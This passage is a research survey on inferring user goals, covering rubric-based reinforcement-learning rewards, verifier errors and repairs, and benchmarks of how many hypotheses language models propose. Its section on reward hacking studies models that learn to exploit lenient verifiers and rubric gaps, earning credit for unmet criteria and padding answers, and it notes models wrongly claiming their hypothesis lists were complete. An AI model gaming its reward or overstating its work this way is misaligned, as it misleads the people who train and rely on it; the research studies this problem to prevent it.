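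Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments on household tasks suggest that proposals matter in conversation too. Their assistant, REVOIR, has a language model propose and weigh natural-language hypotheses about what the user wants, and it asks a question only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, it planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 49.5 per cent of the preferences of users it hadn't seen before, about the same as an assistant that always asked questions and asked eleven times as many. When the prompt also contained other users' preferences as examples, the figure rose to 56 per cent. The examples may have helped the model think of preferences it would otherwise have missed, or they may have improved the weights it gave to those it had already proposed.

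## Rubrics as training rewards

GOOD and REVOIR use written goals to plan the next step of a conversation, without changing the underlying language models. Researchers also use written goals to train language models. They give each prompt a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and another model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. A rubric is a reward hypothesis for a single prompt. GOOD compares several candidate goals, but a prompt normally has only one rubric, so training doesn't compare it with other hypotheses about what the user wanted.

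### From criteria to a reward

For one answer to one prompt, the reward is

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

Suppose the online shop's coding agent trains on the following rubric and submits two repairs:

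| Criterion | Weight | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is right when an order contains a refunded item | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| The repair avoids deleting existing tests | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The function's arguments stay the same | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| The repair adds a test for refunded orders | 0.3 | No | Yes |

Each repair scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, although repair B leaves the customer's bug in place. A third repair that meets all four criteria scores 1 even if it rewords the log lines that the accounts department's script reads, because no criterion covers them.

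Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A fault that no criterion covers does not affect an answer's score. If the fault tends to occur alongside something that earns points, training makes it more common.

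### Writing rubrics in bulk

Much of this work starts from the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, as in the example above. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points by avoiding them.

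They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the verifier's overall mark from 1 to 10. In that version, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one score, instead of using the weighted sum. It scored only slightly higher than a simpler method in which the verifier compared each answer with the reference answer, so the reference probably accounts for much of the gain.

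Rubrics written without a reference answer were less useful for training than those written with one. In a test on HealthBench prompts, training on them led to a score of 32.0 per cent, against 35.9 per cent with the reference. The higher score was about as good as that from training on the physicians' own rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

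Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, extended the method to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference response and writes criteria that follow some general principles.
2. Several different models do the same, and one model merges their lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
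3. A model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about one edge case and the speed of the program.

RubricHub's medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt. After training on RubricHub, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so this result can't show whether training on rubrics makes a model worse in ways that rubrics miss.

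### When the verifier gives credit too easily

A model trained on a rubric can exploit the verifier's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each domain they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

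A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but had no part in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 new prompts per domain. They picked out the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous test, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

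| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits on the medical prompts, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

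The rise in the table could partly be due to the model having fewer real gains left to make. Once a model has learned what it can, a larger share of its new credits will be verifier mistakes, even if it gets no better at causing them. But HealthBench scores also fell under the weak verifier, from a peak of 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450, while the run with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

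The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent may be its errors. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met, and the strong verifier matched their marks about as well as the individual panel models did. But a credit was counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so the figures leave out wrong credits that only one or two of them rejected.

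The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three types of similar size. In 36 per cent, the answer contained only some of the things the criterion asked for. In 35 per cent, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29 per cent, the verifier accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

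In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether verifiers credit criteria that an answer does not meet. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 remove the text that met a particular criterion. After the deletions, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82 per cent of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70 per cent. In one example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met.

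Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak, so engineers could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap measures only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

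### When the rubric leaves something out

For the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel also compared answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about one point, and by more than twice as much with the weak verifier.

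All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so no criterion subtracted points for a fault. An answer with outdated advice would still lose the points for a criterion such as "avoids outdated advice". A negative weight has the same effect in Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, which rewards an answer for avoiding the fault. But few criteria worked this way, and the rubrics did not check for most faults. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and 8.6 per cent depended on a check for errors or unwanted content.

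Training increased the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more incorrect claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that facts and disclaimers are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Models may add to the imbalance when they write rubrics, because criteria based on a reference answer tend to describe what that answer contains. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model per configuration.

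The judges without the rubric still had instructions to score five qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The reversal therefore comes from comparing a specific rubric with a general one. The general rubric includes things that most patients would care about, but different instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

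The result has held up in medicine and less well elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports similar training on Qwen3-4B, after which two judges compared the answers without a rubric. These are the shares of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
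| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. On science tasks they reached nearly opposite conclusions, so whether rubric training seems to make science answers better or worse depends heavily on the judge.

### Repairs that keep the same requirements

The simplest repair is to compute the reward from only part of the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a group, so the scores stay comparable. A model may learn, for example, to open every answer with a tidy summary because that counts as "well-organized". With dropout, this earns points only at steps that keep that criterion.

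The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade their answers to questions from other benchmarks. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
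| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak, so an engineer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was worse than dropping none. Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and improved the results in both domains.

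Dropout can't make up for a missing criterion, because an answer loses no points for an unlisted fault, whichever of the listed criteria are selected. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over the random selections, an answer's lead over the rest of its group is a scaled-down version of its lead under the full rubric.

Another remedy is to change how the criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum, because a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones, as repair B did. The study measured this with physician-written HealthBench criteria that were kept out of training. These criteria test whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, which the study calls appropriateness. After ordinary rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on the detailed HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1,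 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

The study's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = Σ Wⱼsⱼ / Σ Wⱼ

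Here Wⱼ is the total weight of group j, and sⱼ is 1 if all its criteria hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop's rubric groups the correct total with keeping the existing tests, and the unchanged arguments with the new test. Repair A still scores 0.66, but repair B falls to 1.0 / 2.9, or 0.34. Meeting one criterion is now worth little unless the answer is likely to meet the rest of its group.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what was lost during training. Having the verifier score the whole list at once gave 36.7. Training on the ordinary sum with answers 42 per cent shorter gave only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Changing only the weights didn't help either, giving 25.3.

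Both explanations have support. Combining the criteria differently recovers part of the loss, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues, but most of the loss remains, which is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics omit too much. Grouping can make an existing criterion harder to ignore, but it can't add the missing criterion for the log lines.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric rewrites the rubric as training goes on. For each criterion, the verifier gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts, so a verifier that notices missing content can no longer give full credit. At the end of each training stage, the system makes two changes:

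- It raises the weights of the types of criteria that the model fails most often, within limits that keep essential criteria above optional ones.
- It proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

The system accepts new wording only if it makes the verifier agree more closely with a panel of stronger models and a separate check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. By design, revision can't add a missing requirement.

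MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed rubric. It beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single run. Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, against 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. The revisions apparently helped by responding to the model's errors at each stage, not by producing a final rubric that stated the goal better.

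### Repairs that add a requirement

In the full version of ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a single description that ends with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. Before training, the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk medical test to answers for 300 clinical cases. The ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points because no criterion forbade the test, while ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8.

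Appropriateness was 36.8 with the failure clauses and 34.5 without them, a small difference given how much results varied between runs. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so the model can gain by writing more, and its answers were about three times as long as before training. A failure clause can add a missing criterion only if the language model anticipates the fault before training starts.

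Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a requirement that applies to every prompt. They point out that the ordinary reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Their method, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. A verifier model checks each sentence for errors. To judge necessity, it matches sentences to criteria, and each criterion divides one unit of credit equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the verifier sets for the answer. With precision P and recall R, the reward is

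reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives recall more influence. With β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38, while one with 0.6 for both scores 0.6. Adding padding to collect a few more criteria no longer pays.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with simpler ways of adding what the rubric lacked. After training on the medical prompts, GPT-5.4 compared each model's answers with the untrained model's:

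| Training reward | Recall | Preferred to the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| More weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| New criteria at every training step | 38.7% | 10.6% | 3.6 times |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

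The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, which is almost what FORK measures. They made little difference as items in a weighted sum, presumably because a model could fail both and earn more points on other criteria. Adding the missing criterion was not enough until the reward stopped points from other criteria from making up for failing it.

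GPT-5.4 judged the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which cover much the same qualities that FORK trains for, so the 68 per cent partly measures how well FORK met its own training target. With different instructions, the judge preferred FORK's answers 84.8 per cent of the time. A simpler version of FORK, in which the verifier directly judged whether each sentence was necessary, did equally well on that test.

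FORK's precision term adds general requirements but increases the harm from leaving specific ones out of the rubric. A sentence that addresses no criterion gets no credit and counts as unnecessary. If the shop's coding agent warned that its repair changes the log lines, the warning wouldn't affect the reward under the ordinary rubric, but would lower it under FORK. MetaRubric discourages padding by multiplying the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that depends on relevance, coherence and concision. It also caps the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims. These checks don't depend on the list of criteria, so a relevant warning needn't lower the score.

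OnlineRubrics, in the table's fourth row, writes new criteria at every training step. A language model compares the current model's answers with the untrained model's and writes criteria for the differences, which can catch faults that appear only as the model changes. The weighted sum may explain part of OnlineRubrics' low score of 10.6 per cent, but a variant of FORK that also wrote new criteria at every step, to judge precision, reached only 14.3 per cent. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training, on the grounds that repairs during training leave the rubrics' defects in place.

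In all these methods, the new requirements come from the researchers or from a language model that sees the prompt, the existing criteria and perhaps some answers. These methods will probably miss a concern that this material doesn't reveal, such as the accounts department's.

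## How many of the possible hypotheses a model produces

To find out what share of the possible hypotheses a language model misses, researchers need a complete list of the hypotheses that fit the evidence. Nobody has such a list for a real person's goals, but a computer can write one for a small puzzle.

### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, built a benchmark from three kinds of puzzle. In each, many hypotheses fit the observations, and an ordinary program finds them all:

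- **Causal graphs.** Arrows connect a few labelled points, and disturbing one point affects every point that the arrows lead to from there. The model sees the effects of some disturbances and proposes arrangements of arrows.
- **Block structures.** The model sees which squares of a grid look occupied from above and proposes stacks of blocks. With three occupied squares and up to three blocks on each, 27 structures fit.
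- **Boolean rules.** Two parents each have or lack a trait. The model sees whether the offspring has it for some combinations of parents, and proposes rules built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a model makes N proposals for a puzzle with M admissible hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that fit all the observations. The benchmark computes three scores:

validity = proposals that fit the observations / N

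uniqueness = proposals that differ from all earlier ones / N

recovery = different proposals that fit the observations / M

Recovery is coverage measured against a complete list of admissible hypotheses. Suppose a puzzle has eight admissible hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals, of which one is wrong and nine repeat the same three correct hypotheses. Its validity is 90 per cent (nine of ten proposals are correct), its uniqueness is 40 per cent (four of ten are distinct) and its recovery is 37.5 per cent (it found three of eight hypotheses). A model that only repeats one correct answer has perfect validity but can have very low recovery.

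### A few favourites and a long tail

Chen and colleagues explain why this can happen with a short calculation. Assume that every proposal is valid and that the model draws each one independently. As before, hypothesis h then has a 1 − (1 − q(h))ᴺ chance of appearing at least once in N draws, so

expected recovery = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − q(h))ᴺ]

where the sum runs over all M admissible hypotheses.

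Now suppose that K favourites have a combined probability of α. Each favourite adds at most one to the expected number of hypotheses found. Each of the others adds at most N × q(h), because the chance that something appears at least once can't exceed the average number of times it appears. The probabilities of the others add up to 1 − α, which gives

expected number found ≤ K + N(1 − α)

For example, let there be 50 admissible hypotheses, of which five share 98 per cent of the probability equally. The other 45 share the remaining 2 per cent, or about one in 2,250 each. With 100 proposals, the bound is 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7, and the exact expectation is very close to it. The table compares this model with one that writes all 50 hypotheses equally often:

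| Proposals | Expected number found, five favourites | Expected number found, no favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 50 |
| 6,700 | 48 | 50 |

An engineer would need about 6,700 proposals for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a particular rare hypothesis, and about 15,000 for the same chance of seeing all 45 rare ones.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines coverage differently, as the share of the model's probability that a set of outputs captures. By that definition, the five most probable hypotheses alone have a coverage of 98 per cent, although they are only a tenth of the total, so the measure would hide how many are missing. The definition suits arithmetic questions, where the model usually gives the right answer a high probability and a vote among the outputs can select it. It doesn't help anyone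 find a goal to which the model gives a low probability.

### What HypoSpace found

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, usually allowing as many proposals as there were admissible hypotheses. On small puzzles, the best models found nearly all the admissible hypotheses. GPT-5 recovered 99 per cent of the graphs with six points and 99 per cent of the 27 block structures. GPT-4o, an older model, recovered only 7 per cent of the same graphs. Although 73 per cent of its proposals were valid, it kept repeating proposals it had already made.

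The researchers then gave three of the strongest models larger puzzles. These are the results, along with those for the hardest Boolean puzzles:

| Puzzle | Model | Validity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 causal graphs | GPT-5 | 100% | 71% |
| 160 causal graphs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% |
| 160 causal graphs | Grok-4 | 100% | 58% |
| 125 block structures | GPT-5 | 100% | 75% |
| 125 block structures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 65% |
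| 125 block structures | Grok-4 | 100% | 79% |
| Hardest Boolean rules | GPT-5 | 65% | 48% |
| Hardest Boolean rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 47% |
| Hardest Boolean rules | Grok-4 | 41% | 37% |

On the graphs and blocks, models fell short only because they repeated hypotheses. On the Boolean rules, the stronger models also wrote rules that didn't fit the observations, broke the limits on the allowed form, or reworded a rule they had already given.

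The models also tended to propose simple hypotheses. On the hardest Boolean puzzles, at least 96 per cent of each model's valid proposals used three operators or fewer, and no model found any of the admissible rules with four or five operators.

In a smaller test, a single observation left 40 admissible rules, and the researchers asked three models to explain their reasoning. GPT-4o found nine rules and wrote that it had covered every possibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both wrote that they stopped because they had enough. A model's statement that its list of goals is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is.

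Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably improve recovery. On the hardest Boolean puzzles, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 moved recovery from 46 to 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 23 to 25 for Claude Opus 4 and from 9 to 11 for GPT-4o. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Tripling the number of proposals raised recovery by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but lowered it by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini.

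### Asking for complex hypotheses separately

Chen and colleagues also tried to direct the search with stratified decoding, in which the prompt asks for hypotheses of one complexity at a time, such as rules with no operators, then one operator, then two. The hypotheses must still fit the observations and differ from earlier proposals. Each level's share of the proposals matches its share of the admissible hypotheses.

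They compared this with the ordinary method on Boolean rules. The published percentages fit a set of 78 admissible rules, 49 simple ones and 29 with more than three operators. No model recovered any of the 29 with the ordinary method:

| Model | Recovery, ordinary | Recovery, stratified | Complex rules recovered, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% | 0% |
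| Grok-4 | 33.3% | 37.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

Four models did better overall, and the two best did worse because they used proposals on complex rules that they mostly couldn't find. Only Grok-4 recovered more than one complex rule.

The method also depends on the answer key, since the researchers divided the proposals according to how many admissible rules each level contained, and nobody knows that number for human goals. The designers of the online shop's coding agent could still ask separately for goals about the result, the look of the repair and other people who use the program. The last request might well produce a goal involving the accounts department. But the designers would have to think of the categories, and a goal outside all of them would be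 as easy to miss as before.

### What the puzzles say about goals

HypoSpace's calculation describes its own experiments poorly because it assumes independent draws, whereas the prompts in the experiments include the model's earlier proposals. With 160 independent draws, a model would recover on average at most 63 per cent of the 160 graphs, which it would achieve by giving every graph the same probability. GPT-5 recovered 71 per cent, and 99 per cent on the smaller sets, so it must have used the list of earlier proposals to avoid repeating itself. Extra independent draws also cannot lower expected recovery, so Gemini's 9.9-point drop is either noise or an effect of the longer prompt.

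Systems such as those of Ellis and of Wang and colleagues draw their first hypotheses independently, or nearly so. The calculation applies directly to these systems, and their coverage may be worse than HypoSpace's scores suggest.

The Boolean results are less alarming than they look because many of the rules counted as different make the same predictions. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so the 78 admissible rules can make at most 16 different sets of predictions. HypoSpace merges some equivalent forms, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but it counts "x and (x or y)" as different from "x", although both always give the same result. A system that learns goals loses nothing by missing a second way of writing a goal it already has.

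A preference for simple hypotheses may also be reasonable. HypoSpace counts every admissible hypothesis equally, including any as odd as "97 and 16" in the Number Game. If almost nobody has the unusual goals, skipping them avoids unnecessary work.

The puzzles are small. A request with ten plausible readings is closer in size to the sets on which GPT-5 was nearly perfect than to the set of 160 graphs. But a puzzle's rules specify everything a hypothesis may contain, so even perfect recovery on puzzles wouldn't show that a model could think of the log lines. GOOD's model also had to supply its own candidates, and it usually seems to have missed the right one on the science questions.

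### Newer models on practical tasks

Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested four newer open-weight models, including GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on five practical tasks. In one, the model lists up to seven possible diagnoses per attempt for each of 302 published medical cases, and its score is the share of a human-written list of diagnoses that it names within five attempts. In another, the model tries to repair 230 real security faults, and the paper counts how many different sets of functions the successful repairs change.

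The model that did best on a single attempt often wasn't the one that produced the most possible hypotheses over several. On the repairs, none of the five settings with the best single-attempt quality was among the five with the best coverage, and their coverage was on average 25 per cent below the best. Letting a model reason before answering improved single attempts in 44 of 60 comparisons but coverage in only 36.

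Here, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, though in 25 of those it made single attempts worse. The result may differ from HypoSpace's because of how the attempts were sampled. Le Bronnec and Yokota drew them independently, so the most likely answers would have kept recurring at a low temperature, whereas HypoSpace's prompts included the models' earlier proposals.

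Showing the model its earlier attempts and asking for something different raised coverage by 16 per cent on average for designing molecules and 8 per cent for searching for evidence, but lowered it by 8 per cent for diagnoses and 12 per cent for repairs. Coverage of repairs fell in all eight settings tested. So an engineer can't assume that asking for different goals will produce more of the relevant ones.

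Diagnosis is the most similar of these tasks to guessing a goal, because the evidence is incomplete and several explanations are worth considering. The model's answers are scored against the diagnoses the doctors wrote down, so it gets no credit for a sensible diagnosis they left out, and a diagnosis that both the doctors and the model missed doesn't affect the score.

### How varied the outputs are

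In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 claim that language models converge on much the same answers. They looked at open-ended writing, where no list of right answers exists, and asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river.

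The answers contained 37 different comparisons, most of them rare. Of these, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the models. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. This suggests that asking a model for a list brings out ideas that it hardly ever gives as its single answer. Pooling models from several companies also seems less useful than it sounds, because the river dominated the whole pool.

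Rewording the request, for example by asking for a poet's startling imagery, greatly increased the usual measures of variety, which compare the texts' embeddings. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of different ideas, which counts rare ideas as fractions, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. A set of goals can likewise look varied because the goals are worded differently.

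These results don't show that models are narrower than people. People have long compared time to a river, and the researchers had no reliable human answers for comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the small sample they collected online. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in an alchemy game where players decide which of six potions to learn to brew. Compared with 175 people, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easier potions more often, and most models tended to repeat their last choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. Fifty runs of one model varied little, while people differed widely, so fifty samples from a model are a poor substitute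 for asking fifty people. Telling models to act as the human participants barely changed this. Players chose from a fixed list of potions, so the study does not test which goals models can invent.

Training can widen the range of answers a model produces. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for unusual correct solutions, then compared its solutions for 20 contest problems with the methods people had published, usually three to five per problem. With 32 attempts, the trained model and the original covered the same share of methods on 16 problems. On the four most complex, the trained model covered more, and in one case it found all five methods where the original found two. To apply this to goals, trainers would need a way to tell whether an unusual goal is correct.

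### Goals that people invented

The best evidence on what people's own goals look like comes from an experiment in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024). Each participant invented a one-player game, with a way of scoring it, in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. This produced 98 games, described in ordinary English.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that reads a recording of someone's actions in the room and returns a score. Each program must contain preferences, which describe what the player should do, and scoring rules. It may also contain instructions for setting up the room and ending the game. In a simple throwing game, the program checks that the player held a ball, that the ball then moved without being held, and that it ended up in the bin.

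They built the programming language by reading the descriptions, looking for recurring elements, and adding to the language when a game didn't fit. So they built this hypothesis space after seeing the goals it had to contain, an advantage that a system meeting a new person doesn't have. Even then, they left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They also acknowledge that "I want to do well in school" has no obvious program.

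People's goals also had a few common patterns and many rare ones. The researchers broke the programs into basic structures, ignoring which objects were involved. Five structures made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 of the 126 structures occurred only once. A proposer limited to the five most common structures could describe much of what people invented but would lack the parts that made some games unusual.

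Davidson and colleagues then generated new games using an evolutionary search, without a language model. The search changes programs at random and scores them on how much they resemble the human games. To keep the results varied, it sorts programs into 2,000 cells by features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking they involve, and keeps the highest-scoring program in each cell. The human games fall into 47 of these cells.

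A hundred people rated three sets of games without knowing their origin: human games, generated games from the same cells, and generated games from cells with no human game. GPT-4 had put all the games into similar English. Ratings of human games and generated games from the same cells did not differ significantly on any of seven questions. Raters found the games from cells with no human game harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The researchers had already dropped the ten weakest of these games, so the true gap is probably larger.

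This could mean that people don't want such goals, or that the generator was bad at inventing them. Some of the distant games combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks, which suggests that the generator was at fault. An empty cell is also weak evidence about what people want, because 98 games could fill at most 98 cells. The result is a reason to be wary of using ratings to test a system that must guess goals. Raters will approve of candidates that resemble known goals, so a search that aims for their approval will stay near those goals. The measure that guided this search had the same tendency, since the games it scored highly were rated more human-like but less creative.

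### Weighting coverage by what a miss would cost

A simple count treats a second way of writing "x" as equal to the accounts department's script. A better measure would weight each hypothesis by the expected cost of leaving it out:

weighted coverage = Σ w(h) over the hypotheses found / Σ w(h) over all admissible hypotheses

w(h) = P(h) × L(h)

Here P(h) is the probability that the person has goal h, given the evidence. L(h) is the loss if the person has goal h but the system never considered it and acts on the best of its other candidates. If every weight is equal, this measure is HypoSpace's recovery. If a missing hypothesis would lead to the same actions as one already on the list, its L is zero.

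Suppose, with invented numbers, that four goals fit the evidence about the online shop:

| Goal | P | L | Weight | Proposer A | Proposer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the reported bug | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | Found | Missed |
| Keep the function's arguments | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | Found | Found |
| Make the smallest edit | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | Found | Missed |
| Leave the log lines alone | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | Missed | Found |

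Proposer A finds three of the four goals, and B finds only two. A's goals also have a 95 per cent chance of including the right one, compared with 35 per cent for B. But A's weighted coverage is 43 per cent (3.8 / 8.8), compared with 91 per cent (8.0 / 8.8) for B.

Le Bronnec and Yokota's method has a similar form. Their estimate of coverage weights each useful outcome, and in the evidence task the weights come from experts who judged how much each part of an answer matters. They averaged over independent attempts, which can also be done here. If w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h and q(h) is the probability that the model proposes it, the expected weighted coverage after N independent proposals is Σ w(h)[1 − (1 − q(h))ᴺ] / Σ w(h). This is low when the model rarely proposes the goals with large weights.

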